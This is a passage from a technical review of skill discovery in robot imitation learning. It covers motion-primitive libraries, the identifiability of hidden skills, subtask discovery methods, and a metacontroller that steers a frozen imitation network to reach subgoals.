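| Selector's choice, rotation and correction | 67.1 | 83.0 | 82.0 |

The formula counts losses as positive numbers, but the researchers report changes in success, so losses are negative in their results. For ACT, quantization changes success by +1.4 points, selection by −0.9 and execution by −12.1. Starting from the reference,

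78.8 + 1.4 − 0.9 − 12.1 = 67.2,

which matches the measured 67.1% apart from rounding. The +1.4 is within the noise and is not evidence that the library improves ACT on these tasks.

Diffusion Policy shows the same pattern, with changes of +1.2, −0.5 and −10.3. The flow-matching selector's changes are +1.5, −0.4 and 0.0, so it loses nothing in execution and performs about as well as its reference.

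The split depends somewhat on the order of the substitutions. The researchers also tried substituting the selector's rotation and correction first, while keeping the reference's choice of element, and then substituting the selector's choice.

| Change in success | ACT | Flow matching | Diffusion Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection, choice substituted first | −0.9 | −0.4 | −0.5 |
| Execution, choice substituted first | −12.1 | 0.0 | −10.3 |
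| Selection, correction substituted first | −0.6 | +2.7 | −1.8 |
| Execution, correction substituted first | −12.4 | −3.1 | −9.0 |

The conclusion for ACT and Diffusion Policy is the same in both orders. For flow matching, the selector's corrections lower performance by 3.1 points when paired with the reference's choices, but hardly at all when paired with the selector's own choices. The selector's choices and corrections seem to suit each other, so the loss from either one depends on the other.

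### Forcing a different choice

A small selection loss could mean that the selector chooses well, or that the correction makes up for any bad choice. To find out which, Li and colleagues forced MPQ to use an element other than the nearest one, while the reference still supplied the rotation and correction. For ACT, using the second-nearest element lowered the success rate by 6.2 points, the fifth-nearest by 18.9, the twentieth-nearest by 54.9, and a random one by 68.7, to about 11%. The declines were similar for the other two policies.

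Choosing an element other than the nearest isn't always a mistake. An ACT selector trained from scratch picked the nearest element only 26% of the time, and more than a quarter of its choices were outside the nearest 20. With the reference's corrections, it still succeeded in 78.7% of episodes. When the researchers kept the same mix of near and distant choices but made them at random moments, success fell to 45.0%. The selector's unusual choices therefore suited the situations in which it made them, and judging it by how often it agrees with the nearest element would greatly underestimate it.

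Another test varied the limit on the correction. In one training run of ACT, success was 58.8% with no correction (β = 0) and 79.4% at the standard limit, and larger limits did not raise it further. Even without correction, success was only 2.9 points lower with the unusual choices of the selector trained from scratch than with the nearest elements, so the correction was not compensating for bad choices.

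The difference between 58.8% and 79.4% is due partly to the arm's path and partly to what controls the gripper. MPQ passes the policy's gripper command through unchanged if any correction is allowed, but otherwise the gripper follows the library element. Another set of tests, averaged over three training runs, helps separate the two effects. Success was 58.5% at β = 0, 64.6% at 0.1, 71.9% at 0.25 and 79.2% at 0.5. The policy controlled the gripper in the last three cases, so the rise of about 15 points from 64.6% to 79.2% comes from the arm's corrections alone.

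### Deleting elements

With an explicit library, researchers can also delete a movement without retraining the policy. ACT's most-used element was number 149, a near-idle motion that accounted for 5% of chunks. It was ten times as common in failed episodes as in successful ones, but deleting it only changed the success rate from 79.4% to 79.2%. The robot may idle more once it is already stuck.

Deleting five heavily used elements, which together made up 12% of chunks, gave 79.3%. Neighbouring elements can take over, and the correction covers much of the remaining difference. With no correction, deleting one element gave 60.7% and deleting five gave 57.6%, close to the 58.8% of the full library. A deletion test can therefore make a movement look unimportant only because the library contains a good substitute. To show that the robot needs that kind of movement, an observer would have to delete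 the substitutes too.

Deletion doesn't always remove a behaviour, either. Li and colleagues set a speed threshold and deleted the 64 elements that reached it, a quarter of the library. ACT alone reached the threshold in 28.4% of its chunks, and ACT with the full library in 19.6%. Deleting the elements lowered the share to 11.9% with no loss of success. Some fast movements remained because the correction could add speed to a slower element. Halving the correction limit reduced the share to 4.5%, but success fell to 69.1%. The fast movements disappeared only when there was no correction, and success was then 53.7%.

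### Why the corrections fail

The cause of the execution loss is only partly clear. MPQ computes its correction from the reference's prediction, which specifies where the movement should go, while the selector has to learn the correction from the observation. In the ACT selector trained from scratch, the network that learns the correction doesn't receive the chosen element as an input. Adding this input raised success to about 70%, compared with 65.6% for a network of similar size without it, but this was still 10 points below the reference with MPQ. Removing the limit on the correction didn't help.

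This selector's corrections were wrong mainly in direction. On held-out recordings, the typical distance between the executed movement and the demonstration was 0.94. Correcting only the direction reduced this distance to 0.62, while correcting only the length gave 0.96.

For Diffusion Policy, the correction network already receives the chosen element. A larger network raised the selector's success from 82.0% to 85.8%, but execution still accounted for a loss of 6.3 points. The flow-matching selector also generates its corrections from noise but avoids this loss, and the experiments don't establish why.

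### Reconstruction accuracy as a guide

Researchers often judge a codebook by how accurately it reproduces recorded movements. Li and colleagues compared this measure with closed-loop success and found three ways it could mislead.

ACT with MPQ matched ACT alone once the library had 128 elements. Reconstruction kept improving up to 512 elements, so someone who used it to choose the library size would pick a library several times larger than the tasks required. An observer would also have more elements to name and test.

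Reconstruction quality was also a poor guide to the library's design. Scaling all movements to a standard size, in addition to rotating them to a standard direction, gave the best reconstruction of the designs compared but lowered success from 79.4% to 74.4% in one training run.

The third problem appears when a library is used on new tasks. On RoboCasa, another set of simulated household tasks, the LIBERO-90 library lowered the three policies' scores by between 4 and 8 points, while a library built from RoboCasa's own demonstrations caused no measurable loss. Reconstruction was only slightly better with RoboCasa's own library, at 92.0% against 89.0%, so it was a weak indicator of the loss. Usage perplexity, the effective number of elements in use, showed a larger difference. The RoboCasa demonstrations used the equivalent of 100 elements from the LIBERO-90 library and 167 from their own.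 Building a new 256-element library from both sets of demonstrations removed most of the loss without retraining the policy.

Perplexity didn't account for every difference in performance. On LIBERO-10, a set of ten longer tasks, ACT gained 5.6 points with a library built from those tasks and nothing with the LIBERO-90 library. The two libraries had similar perplexities (186 and 165) and almost identical reconstruction accuracy.

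Chen, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reconstruction*, trained 22 systems that use learned codebooks to turn action chunks into codes and back. They also found that low reconstruction error led to good control only some of the time on three simulated tasks, although high error always led to poor control. Within a group of layered codebook designs, higher error even tended to go with higher success, with rank correlations between 0.35 and 0.50.

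One reason is that the policy must predict the codes from what the robot sees, and it often produces sequences that never occur in the encoded demonstrations. Reconstruction training doesn't control what those sequences decode to. Chen and colleagues trained the decoder to tolerate slightly wrong codes and made the codes easier to predict. Average success rose by 10 to 11 points, even though this second change increased reconstruction error by about 7%. MPQ avoids part of this problem because even a wrongly chosen element is a movement a demonstrator made.

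### What the name of a movement leaves out

Li and colleagues studied control rather than interpretability, so the lesson for an observer is an inference from their results. The name of the chosen movement matters, since random choices nearly always made the robot fail. But much of the difference between success and failure can come from continuous adjustments that aren't part of the name. The ACT and Diffusion Policy selectors chose well but still lost 10 to 12 points through their rotations and corrections.

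A log of element names would also need to include the adjustments, as with continuous skill parameters. MPQ makes this easier than most designs because the element, the rotation, the correction and its limit are all explicit. The gripper command bypasses the library, so in most settings the list of elements does not show when the robot grasps or releases an object, and the command needs its own record.

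A complete log would still describe only the robot's movements. When MPQ runs on a reference policy, it picks the element after the policy has predicted the chunk, so the choice doesn't explain why the policy made that prediction. Each element also covers about a second, and a reach for a cup looks much like a reach for the plate behind it.

These results may not carry over to the longer skills in models such as LISA, where one code can stand for a whole task. Both the simulations and the real-robot test used one type of arm, and the real-robot test covered one task. All the selectors used the network design or trained features of their reference policy. The losses are measured against that reference policy, which is imperfect, so a selector that chose or corrected movements better could outperform it.

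## Whether demonstrations determine the skills

Two researchers could train sound models on the same demonstrations and find different skills, yet predict the recorded actions equally well. Skills are identifiable if the data determine them uniquely, apart from their numbering. *Identifiable Markov Switching Models with Instantaneous Effects and Exponential Families* (2026) gives the standard definition for models that switch between hidden regimes: if two models assign the same probability to every possible recording, they must have the same regimes, though possibly numbered differently.

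### Two explanations of a coin flip

Suppose a robot has one state and two actions, left and right, and the demonstrator takes each half the time with no pattern. One model has two deterministic skills, "always left" and "always right", and its selector picks between them at random at every step. Another model has two identical skills, each of which flips a fair coin. The two-level formula gives the probability of moving left as

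0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5 for the deterministic skills, and

0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5 for the coin-flip skills.

In both models each step is independent of the last, so both give any particular sequence of n actions probability 1/2ⁿ. More recordings therefore would not help distinguish them. Many other pairs of skills fit too, such as one that moves left 75% of the time and one that does so 25% of the time.

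An observer who knows the code would learn 1 bit about the action, the maximum possible, in the model with deterministic skills, but nothing about it in the model with coin-flip skills. Running a trained network with one code at a time would quickly show which kind of skill it has, but not which kind the demonstrator had.

### What timing adds

Skills normally last for several steps, and this affects the sequence of actions in the data. Suppose a skill ends with probability 0.1 after each step and the selector then picks evenly between the two, possibly choosing the same one again. The robot repeats its last action with probability 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95 if the skills are deterministic, but only 0.5 if they are coin flips. A recording of a few dozen steps would usually be enough to tell these two models apart.

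Pairs of neighbouring actions do not settle every case, however. The table adds two models that repeat the last action equally often.

| Probability of left under each skill | Chance that a skill ends | Next action is the same | Action two steps later is the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 0.1 | 95% | 90.5% |
| 0.75 and 0.25 | 0.1 | 61% | 60% |
| 1 and 0 | 0.775 | 61% | 53% |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | any | 50% | 50% |

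We can distinguish the two middle models only by comparing actions two steps apart. Long, noisy skills produce a weak pattern that lasts, while short, deterministic skills produce a pattern that fades.

Gassiat, Cleynen and Robin (2013), in *Finite state space non parametric Hidden Markov Models are in general identifiable*, proved that three consecutive observations are enough to determine the skills under certain conditions. Their theorem covers hidden Markov models, in which each observation depends only on the current hidden state, as does the next hidden state. The number of hidden states must be known. No state's distribution of observations may be a weighted combination of the others', which rules out identical skills. The table of switching probabilities must also have full rank, which with two skills means that the current skill must affect which one comes next.

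The theorem cannot apply to three skills when there are only two actions. For example, a skill that moves left half the time is the average of "always left" and "always right". *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables* (2008) shows that longer runs of observations can identify such models generically, meaning for all but a negligible set of parameter values.

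Even knowing the timing perfectly would not prove that the demonstrator had skills. A single policy that remembers its last action and repeats it 95% of the time produces exactly the same runs as the two deterministic skills. The theorem identifies the hidden states assuming that a model with such states generated the data, and it does not rule out a policy with memory.

### When skills depend on the state

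A robot's actions depend on what it sees, and so does the moment when it changes skill. *On the Identifiability of Switching Dynamical Systems* (2023) proved that regimes with non-linear dynamics can be identifiable, but its experiments used switching that ignored the state. Balsells-Rodas, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Identifiable and Consistent Recurrent Switching Dynamical Systems*, extended the theory to switching that depends on the state. For a system whose states are observed directly, their theorem has four main conditions:

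- In each regime, the next state is a very smooth function of the current one plus Gaussian noise, and the regimes differ in their functions or their noise.
- The switching probabilities also vary very smoothly with the state.
- In some region of states, every regime continues with a probability above one half.
- For each regime, some sequence of states in that region is clearly more likely under that regime than under any other.

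The data then determine the number of regimes, how each one behaves and when it switches, up to renaming. Greater persistence can partly make up for less distinctiveness, and vice versa. With three equally likely regimes that continue at least 90% of the time, one step is enough to single out a regime if that step is more than 2.3 times as likely under it as under either of the others. Weaker differences require longer histories.

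Balsells-Rodas and colleagues tested their method on videos of a ball bouncing in a box, where the four regimes were the ball's diagonal directions. On held-out videos, the method identified the regimes perfectly in the observed part and scored 0.932 out of 1 on the steps it had to predict. A version whose switching ignored the ball's position scored 0.867 on the observed part and 0.362 on the predicted steps. But a network with memory and no regimes produced almost equally good videos after 500 steps, with a visual error of 0.028 compared with the method's 0.027, so good prediction is weak evidence that a system has separate regimes.

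Applying this theorem to robot skills would take care. A regime describes how the state changes, which depends on both the demonstrator's choices and the physics of the scene. A robot's motion can also change abruptly when its gripper touches an object such as a cup, which fits poorly with the theorem's smoothness conditions.

*Open-World Skill Discovery from Unsegmented Demonstrations* (2025) has the more modest goal of finding only the boundaries between skills. It detects them from jumps in the error of a network that predicts actions. Its theoretical argument assumes that skills change rarely, that actions are predictable while a skill lasts, and that a change of skill brings an action that was unlikely under the old one. If two skills both begin by opening the gripper, a switch between them might not cause a jump in error until several steps later.

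### Finding the right answer in training

Even if the data determine the skills, an algorithm may not find them. In *Provable Hierarchical Imitation Learning via EM*, Zhang and Paschalidis (2020) proved that expectation-maximization, the procedure on which DDO is based, can come close to the expert's true parameters, but their proof requires demanding conditions.

The expert must actually use a two-level policy of the form the learner assumes, with a known number of skills and finite sets of states and actions. Zhang and Paschalidis also add a small, known probability that a skill fails to continue and a random one takes over, because this makes the proof easier. The recording must be long and begin after the expert's behaviour has settled into its long-run pattern. The learner's first guess must be near the truth, and each update from there must have a single best answer. This last condition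 assumes much of what an identifiability theorem would have to prove.

The guarantee then has the form

error after n updates ≤ κⁿ × initial error + Δ/(1 − κ),

where κ measures how much of the error survives each update and must be below 1, and Δ limits the extra error from having a finite recording. If κ is 0.8, the initial error is 0.2 and Δ is 0.01, the limit falls to about 0.07 after ten updates and approaches 0.05. The bound holds with high probability, not certainty.

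Zhang and Paschalidis tested the algorithm on an expert who moved among four positions in a row using two skills, one for each end. The algorithm had to estimate only three numbers, and its initial estimate of each was off by 0.1. The average error fell rapidly at first, then rose slightly after about 300 updates because some runs settled on bad solutions. The recordings ranged from 5,000 to 10,000 steps, and longer ones gave better estimates. The researchers could not verify that κ was below 1, even in this small example.

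The idea of a starting guess near the true parameters is harder to apply to a neural network, because different weights can represent the same function. *On the Identifiability of Switching Dynamical Systems* therefore claims uniqueness only for the functions that the networks compute, not for their weights. This is enough to tell an observer what a skill does, but not how the network produces it.

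### Differences among demonstrators

Recordings of several demonstrators can provide information that recordings of one person lack. *Identifying Latent Actions and Dynamics from Offline Data via Demonstrator Diversity* (Schur, 2026) considers recordings that show who was acting and what happened, but not the actions. For example, a video of a television changing channels does not show whether the set is faulty or someone is using a remote control. If viewers can affect the television only through the remote, and the channel changes more often for some viewers than for others, then viewers using the remote must cause some of the changes.

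For an observation o and a demonstrator e, Schur writes the probability of the next observation o′ as

p(o′|o,e) = Σ_a p(o′|o,a) π_e(a|o).

Each hidden action has the same effect for every demonstrator, but demonstrators choose the actions with different probabilities. Schur proves that the data can determine both the effects and the probabilities, up to renaming the actions, if the number of actions is known, their effects are distinct enough and the demonstrators differ enough. Several solutions may still fit, so the method picks the one whose actions have the least varied effects.

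With two hidden actions, the theorem's requirement that demonstrators differ means that each action must have some demonstrator who always chooses it. Suppose two people move left 80% and 30% of the time. They may both be mixing two actions, one that always moves left and one that always moves right. Or each person may use only one action, which moves left 80% of the time for the first person and 30% for the second. Schur's method picks the second explanation because its actions differ less. The theorem's requirement rules out the first because both people mix actions.

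The result can also fail in parts of the data. If two actions have the same effect in some situation, they can't be told apart there. If the possible observations form disconnected groups, the numbering may differ between groups, so that action 1 in one corresponds to action 2 in another. A few recordings with labelled actions in each group can make the numbering consistent. If demonstrators used robots with different bodies, the demonstrator's identity could affect the outcome directly, which would violate a basic assumption of the proof.

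Schur's hidden actions last one step each, so they are not skills in the sense of options. The same algebra could apply to recorded actions if we replaced the hidden action with a skill and gave each demonstrator their own selector. But every demonstrator would have to perform each skill the same way, and people may grasp a cup differently. The theorem also would not determine when a skill starts or ends.

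### Choosing the shortest description

When several libraries fit, a method needs some reason to prefer one. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Options via Compression*, prefer the library that describes the recordings most briefly. Their method, LOVE, requires the skills to predict the recorded actions well, then minimises

n × H(z),

where n is the average number of skills per recording and H(z) is the entropy of the skill choices.

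Suppose every recording consists of four jobs in a row, each equally likely to be "left, left, right" or "right, right, left". The table compares three ways to divide these 12-step recordings.

| Each skill covers | Skills in library | Skills per recording | Entropy | Description length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One action | 2 | 12 | 1 bit | 12 bits |
| One job | 2 | 4 | 1 bit | 4 bits |
| The whole recording | 16 | 1 | 4 bits | 4 bits |

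The formula correctly rules out one-step skills, but it does not rank a library of two jobs above one of 16 complete recordings. To do that, it would have to include the number of bits needed to describe the skills themselves. Jiang, Liu and colleagues leave this out, and point to evidence that neural networks tend towards simple solutions anyway. LOVE also has a fixed maximum number of skills, and a maximum below 16 would rule out the library of complete recordings. During training, the researchers force each skill to last at least three steps, because the algorithm otherwise tends to get stuck on one-step skills.

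Compression can also favour a single skill that never ends, because its description length is zero. This happens whenever the state alone shows what to do next, even if the demonstrator worked in clear phases.

### Subtasks as selections

Qiu, Zheng and Zhang argue in *Identifying Selections for Unsupervised Subtask Discovery* (2024) that researchers need to define a subtask before trying to find one. In models with a selector, the chosen skill is usually a cause of the action. Qiu and colleagues instead treat a subgoal as an effect of states and actions. For example, shopping and driving to the park bring about a picnic. The recordings include only behaviour that reached the subgoal.

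This is an example of selection, which can make unrelated things appear related. If a college admits applicants who have either high grades or sporting talent, the two may be correlated among its students even if they are unrelated among applicants. Similarly, keeping only the states and actions that achieve a subgoal can create a relationship between them.

Qiu and colleagues distinguish selection from two other roles a hidden variable could play. It could be a confounder, which is a common cause of the state and the action, or an intermediate, through which the state affects the action. Once the hidden variable is known, the state and the action should remain related under selection but be unrelated under either alternative. They make two more predictions and test all three on simulated driving and artificial sequences of colours. In these tests, a low p-value is evidence that two quantities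 are related.

| Tested relationship | Selection predicts | Driving, each step separately | Driving, steps pooled | Colours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State and action, given the subgoal | related | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Subgoal and next action, given the next subgoal | related | 0.0000001 | 0.008 | 0.00 |
| Next state and subgoal, given the state and action | unrelated | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.99 |

The results match the predictions, but so would results from an ordinary two-level policy. Its action depends on both the skill and the state, so the state and the action remain related once the skill is known. The current skill also affects the next state, which affects the next action. Once the state and the action are known, the skill gives no further information about what the environment will do. The tests favour selection only because the alternatives leave out a direct effect of the state on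 the action.

In the colour data, for example, Qiu and colleagues computed each action from the state and the subgoal. The subgoal was therefore a cause of the action, but the tests still indicated selection.

To find the subtasks, the researchers arrange the states and actions in a table X, with one column per time step, and approximate it with repeated patterns:

X_dt ≈ Σ_j Σ_ℓ O_djℓ H_j(t−ℓ).

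O_djℓ is the value of feature d at step ℓ of pattern j, and H marks when each pattern starts. Penalties push the entries of H towards 0 or 1, keep the number of starts low and discourage overlapping patterns. They address two ambiguities that Qiu and colleagues describe: different subtasks can share similar parts, and one subtask can break into smaller ones. The penalties make some possible answers score better than others, but the paper does not prove that the result is unique.

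On the simpler colour sequences, Qiu and colleagues' method found the boundaries with an average F1 score of 0.99 over five random seeds. F1 combines the share of proposed boundaries that are correct with the share of true boundaries that a method finds. LOVE scored 0.91, and VTA, an earlier method without LOVE's compression term, scored 0.82. Qiu and colleagues' method had an advantage in this comparison because the researchers gave it the correct number of subtasks and their exact maximum length. It also worked on simple numerical data, whereas the researchers copied LOVE's score from its original paper.

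In driving, the method split the routes at the two points where they cross. In Kitchen, the simulated benchmark, the learned subtasks helped an agent earn more reward on new combinations of jobs than three competing methods did. But the data may do little to determine the subtasks, as two of the training tasks show. The first was to move the kettle, turn on the bottom burner and then the top burner, and slide open a cabinet. The second was to open the microwave, turn on the same burners in the same order, and open a hinged cabinet. A single skill for both burners would fit these recordings as well as two separate skills. The paper sets the number of Kitchen subtasks to five, although these two tasks include six different jobs.

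Qiu and colleagues say the main limitation of their method is that it cannot yet handle data with both confounders and selections. They show in an appendix that, under their other assumptions, their first test can still detect selection in such data, but they do not recover the confounders. A change in the robot's body or in how the environment responds could therefore affect the recordings without being a subgoal.

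### Comparing separately trained models

Few researchers can verify the conditions of these theorems on real recordings. They can, however, train the same model several times with different random seeds and check whether it finds the same skills. Code numbers are arbitrary, so the codes have to be matched first. One way is to have two models label the same held-out recordings and choose the one-to-one renaming π that makes them agree most often:

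agreement = max_π (share of steps where z′ = π(z)).

The table gives an invented example with three codes. Each cell shows the percentage of all time steps that received that pair of codes.

| | Model B, code 1 | Model B, code 2 | Model B, code 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, code 1 | 2 | 38 | 0 |
| Model A, code 2 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Model A, code 3 | 0 | 10 | 20 |

The best renaming pairs A's codes 1, 2 and 3 with B's codes 2, 1 and 3, which gives 38 + 30 + 20 = 88% agreement. If each model used its codes as often as it does now, but independently of the other model, they would agree 35% of the time under this renaming. The observed agreement is 82% of the way from chance to perfect agreement. Correcting for chance matters because two collapsed models that each use a single code would agree 100% of the time without having learned any structure.

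One-to-one matching can also make compatible libraries look different. If one model has a single code for opening a drawer and another has separate codes for reaching and pulling, at most one of those two can match the first model's code. The full table would show that the two smaller skills fit inside the larger one.

Matched codes may still produce different behaviour, so an observer should also run them from the same starting states and compare what the robot does.

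Some agreement comes from the method itself. Two models that use fixed 10-step windows can change code only at the same regular intervals. The forced alignment in LOKI, the system by Zhu and colleagues, likewise makes recordings of the same task agree. A useful control applies the same method to recordings from a single policy with memory and no skills. If separately trained models agree just as well on those recordings, their agreement on the real data is weak evidence that the demonstrator had skills.

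Studies from 2025 and 2026 rarely report how well separately trained skill libraries agree. The work by Vereecken and colleagues is a partial exception, and its relearned skills differed considerably between seeds. Researchers more often report how much task success or segmentation accuracy varies between seeds, which does not measure agreement between the libraries. Two models that each label 80% of steps correctly could agree on as few as 60% of them if they mislabel different steps.

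### Changing the number and length of skills

An observer should also vary the settings that the designer chose, especially the number of codes, K, and the number of steps each code lasts, H. Suppose a model with 10 codes has one for closing the drawer. With 20 codes, this might split into approaching the drawer and pushing it, and the original name would still describe the pair. But the larger model might instead use one code for approaching either the drawer or the tap. The original skill would then depend on K.

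To see how the window length H affects the skills, it helps to compare code changes with physical events. If the drawer starts to move at step 17, the nearest steps at which models with windows of 5, 10 and 20 steps can change code are 15, 20 and 20, respectively. Timing differences of this size are unavoidable. But if changing H causes the model to group different movements together, the skills themselves are unstable.

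A stable score doesn't show that the skills are stable. *Automating SKILL.md Generation for Computer-Using Agents via Interaction Trajectory Mining* reports a rare test of sensitivity to a segmentation setting, though it varies the threshold for cutting between consecutive actions rather than K or H. The F1 score stayed between 0.524 and 0.538 as the researchers raised the threshold from the 40th to the 60th percentile. If the percentiles are calculated over all pairs of consecutive actions, the share of pairs with a cut between them fell from about 60% to 40%, so about a third of the cuts disappeared.

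Different settings can also yield equally reasonable skills at different levels of detail. Harvey and colleagues made two sets of reference labels for the same Minecraft recordings, one with 44 skills and one that grouped those skills into 14 categories. They describe their "ground truth" labels as annotations based on knowledge of the game, not universal truths. They also gave every method the maximum number of skills, so their comparison does not test whether the methods could find that number from the recordings.

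## Finding skills inside an ordinary imitation policy

A model with a skill layer has to output codes even if the demonstrator never worked in separate phases. In *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025) trained ordinary networks, which have no skill layer, to imitate agents. They then looked for skills in the networks' activations, the numbers each layer passes to the next.

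### Agents with hidden goals

The researchers used two simulated environments in which an agent must visit coloured squares in a set order and avoid walls. In one, the agent moves around a 7-by-7 grid. In the other, the agent is a four-legged robot called the ant, and the policy controls the torque on each of its eight joints.

In the grid world, a subgoal is a fixed pair of colours to visit one after the other. There are four such pairs, and each of the 16 training tasks is a sequence of three pairs. In the ant environment, a subgoal is a single colour. The recordings contain the agent's observations and actions, but not its task, its subgoals or any reward.

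Kobayashi and colleagues trained a transformer on the grid-world recordings and a recurrent network on the ant's. At each step, the network receives all the observations so far and predicts the next action and the next observation:

L = Σ_t [−ln p(a_t|o_1,…,o_t) − λ ln p(o_{t+1}|o_1,…,o_t)]

The first term is the behaviour-cloning loss, and λ sets the weight of the second. Neither term refers to subgoals, but a network can predict the agent's actions better if it infers where the agent is heading. For example, an agent that has just taken three steps towards the red square will probably take a fourth.

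The test tasks are longer than the training tasks and put the subgoals in a new order. The grid-world test has six subgoals in a row, and each one after the first follows a subgoal that it never followed in training.

### Decoding the subgoal

The researchers used linear probes to test whether the grid-world network had inferred the subgoals. A linear probe is a classifier that computes a weighted sum of the network's activations for each possible subgoal and converts the sums into probabilities. The researchers trained the probes using the true subgoals from the simulator as labels, and left the network unchanged.

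Probe accuracy rose from about 30% in the early layers to about 50% roughly halfway through the network, compared with 25% for guessing among four equally common subgoals. No probe could be right at every step, because the first steps towards two different squares can be identical. The probes gave the correct subgoal a higher probability as the agent moved and its destination became clearer.

This shows that the activations contain information about the subgoal, but not that the network uses it to choose actions. A network that computed the subgoal but did not use it could give the same probe accuracy. Testing whether the network uses the information requires changing the activations and checking whether the agent's actions change.

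### Steering the network to a subgoal

Kobayashi and colleagues changed the activations e at one layer with a linear controller, a matrix U:

e ← e + Ue

Suppose a layer has two activations, (2, 1), and U adds half of the first to the second. The result is (2, 2). For activations of (4, 1), the result is (4, 3). The size of the change therefore depends on the activations, whereas some methods add the same vector every time.

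The researchers trained one matrix for each subgoal, again using the true labels, and kept the network's weights fixed. They then ran the agent on the test tasks, switching on the matrices in the right order. The agent completed these tasks at a high rate, although it had never seen the subgoals in that order. The network must already have contained most of what it needed to pursue each subgoal, since the only addition was a linear change at a single layer.

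Probes could read the subgoal from about the middle of the network to the end, but controllers worked best near the middle. The later layers turn a subgoal into a particular movement, and a controller placed near the output leaves few layers to do this. Someone who picks a layer by probe accuracy alone might choose one where the subgoal is easy to read but changing it has little effect.

### Learning when to switch

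These experiments needed someone to supply the subgoals. To do without labels, the researchers froze the imitation network and added a second network, the metacontroller, which works as follows:

1. An encoder reads the activations from the whole recording, including later steps, and outputs a mean μ_t and a variance Σ_t for each step. It draws a proposed code z̃_t, a list of eight numbers, from the corresponding normal distribution.
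2. A switching unit, which has no access to later steps, outputs a number β_t between 0 and 1.
3. The metacontroller combines the proposed code with the previous one.
4. A decoder turns the resulting code z_t into a matrix U_t, which changes the activations in the middle of the imitation network.

The third step uses the equation

z_t = β_t z̃_t + (1 − β_t) z_{t−1}.

Suppose one of the eight numbers was 2 at the previous step and the encoder now proposes −1. If β_t is 0.02, the new value is 1.94, so the code barely changes. If β_t is 0.98, the new value is −0.94, so the proposed code almost completely replaces the old one. A skill lasts as long as β_t stays near 0.

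The metacontroller learns by minimising

Σ_t [−ln p(a_t|o_1,…,o_t, z_1,…,z_t) + α KL(N(μ_t, Σ_t) ‖ N(0, I))].

The first term rewards accurate predictions of the recorded actions. The second, the same kind of penalty that HeLMS applies to its continuous variable, limits how much information about the future the encoder can pass on. The encoder needs some of that information because an agent's first few steps may not reveal its subgoal.

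The penalty also favours skills that last. When β_t is near 0, the proposed code has almost no effect, so the encoder can output the standard normal distribution and incur no penalty. The penalty therefore applies mainly when the model switches skills. The objective has no term that counts switches, and unlike with CompILE, the designer doesn't have to specify a number of segments or a typical length.

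After training, β_t stayed close to 0 or 1 and jumped to 1 when the agent's true subgoal changed, in both the grid world and the ant environment. Kobayashi and colleagues call the segmentation "essentially perfect". They illustrate it with three recordings from each environment. A score over many recordings, like the one Fox and colleagues computed for the surgeons, would be more informative.

To test what the codes do, the researchers also ran the ant under randomly drawn codes, noted which were active when it reached each colour, and reused those codes in other layouts. Switching to a "go to blue" code partway through an episode raised the share of runs that reached the target from 23% to 36%. In another test, they used a code to send the ant from one colour directly to another in an order that never occurred in training, and success rose from 10% to 24%.

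The codes therefore influence where the ant goes, but a name such as "go to blue" would be wrong more often than right. Part of the problem may be that the researchers saved some codes that were active by coincidence, since the ant reached the target in 23% of runs without any code.

Learning the codes also required cleaner data than learning to imitate. The imitation network still developed usable subgoals when the demonstrators took some random actions, but the metacontroller worked better the closer its recordings were to ideal behaviour. The researchers therefore trained it on recordings without the random actions. Recordings of people, who hesitate and correct themselves, might give worse results.

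### Freezing the imitation network

In the most important comparison for skill libraries, the researchers trained the metacontroller and the imitation network together, using the same objective. They varied α and recorded each model's error in predicting the actions and how much information its codes carried, as measured by the penalty.

With the imitation network frozen, the switches matched the subgoal changes over a range of values of α. Where this happened, a small increase in the information carried by the codes greatly improved the predictions. With joint training, this pattern disappeared. For most values of α, the model switched only once, at the start of the recording, even though training had minimised the objective.

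The number of bits needed to specify a task may explain this. If the 16 grid-world tasks are equally common, a single code that identifies the whole task needs log₂ 16 = 4 bits. Identifying three subgoals one at a time, with four choices each time, takes 3 × 2 = 6 bits. When the imitation network can still change, it can learn to carry out an entire task from one code, which uses fewer bits. A frozen network has never learned to do this, so the metacontroller probably has to guide it one subgoal at a time.

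The ant experiments help show that freezing the imitation network matters, not just training it first. In those experiments, the joint version started from the trained imitation network, but its codes still lost the subgoal structure. The grid-world comparison can't separate the two explanations, because its joint version started from random weights.

The comparison has some weaknesses. The researchers judged by hand whether the switches matched the subgoals. They also used a single imitation network, picked at random, for each set of frozen runs, because the curves differed between networks and averaging would have hidden the pattern.

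LISA, DASL and many other skill models train the codes and the skill policy together, so they could in principle reach the same kind of solution. A low training loss would not rule this out, because the model that switched only once had also minimised its objective.

Joint training doesn't always fail, though. DDO uses it, and many of its boundaries matched the experts'. LISA chooses a code every 10 steps, so it can't make just one choice at the start, although it could keep choosing the same code. A designer who wants codes for subtasks could first train an ordinary policy, freeze it and learn the codes on top, then check whether they differ from the codes that joint training finds.

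### Using the skills to learn new tasks

Kobayashi and colleagues then tested whether the skills helped an agent learn the longer test tasks by reinforcement learning. The agent received a reward only if it visited every subgoal in the right order. When it chose actions one at a time, the imitation network succeeded only about once in a million attempts, too rarely to learn from.

With the metacontroller, the agent could explore by trying different codes instead of different movements. The researchers replaced the encoder, which requires future information, with a new policy that chooses a code based on past activations. The agent kept each code until β_t crossed a threshold. Only the new policy learned from the rewards, and everything else stayed frozen. This method reached a high success rate in both environments.

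The jointly trained version, CompILE and ordinary reinforcement learning all failed to learn within a million episodes. The joint version's failure is consistent with the idea that each code stood for a whole training task, since none of those codes would describe a new sequence of subgoals.

CompILE's failure is harder to interpret because the researchers had to adapt the method. Their version used continuous codes and the same type of imitation network, initialized with the trained weights, but it computed its codes from the raw observations instead of the network's activations. The result is therefore evidence only against this version of CompILE in these tasks.

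Another failed version had β_t fixed at 1, so it chose a new code at every step. It started with a fairly high success rate but could not improve on it. Keeping a code for many steps therefore helped the agent learn from its successes as well as find them.

These results measure how useful the skills are for learning, not how well they explain the original policy. A set of codes could describe a policy accurately and still be a poor way to explore new tasks.

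### Known subgoals and unnamed codes

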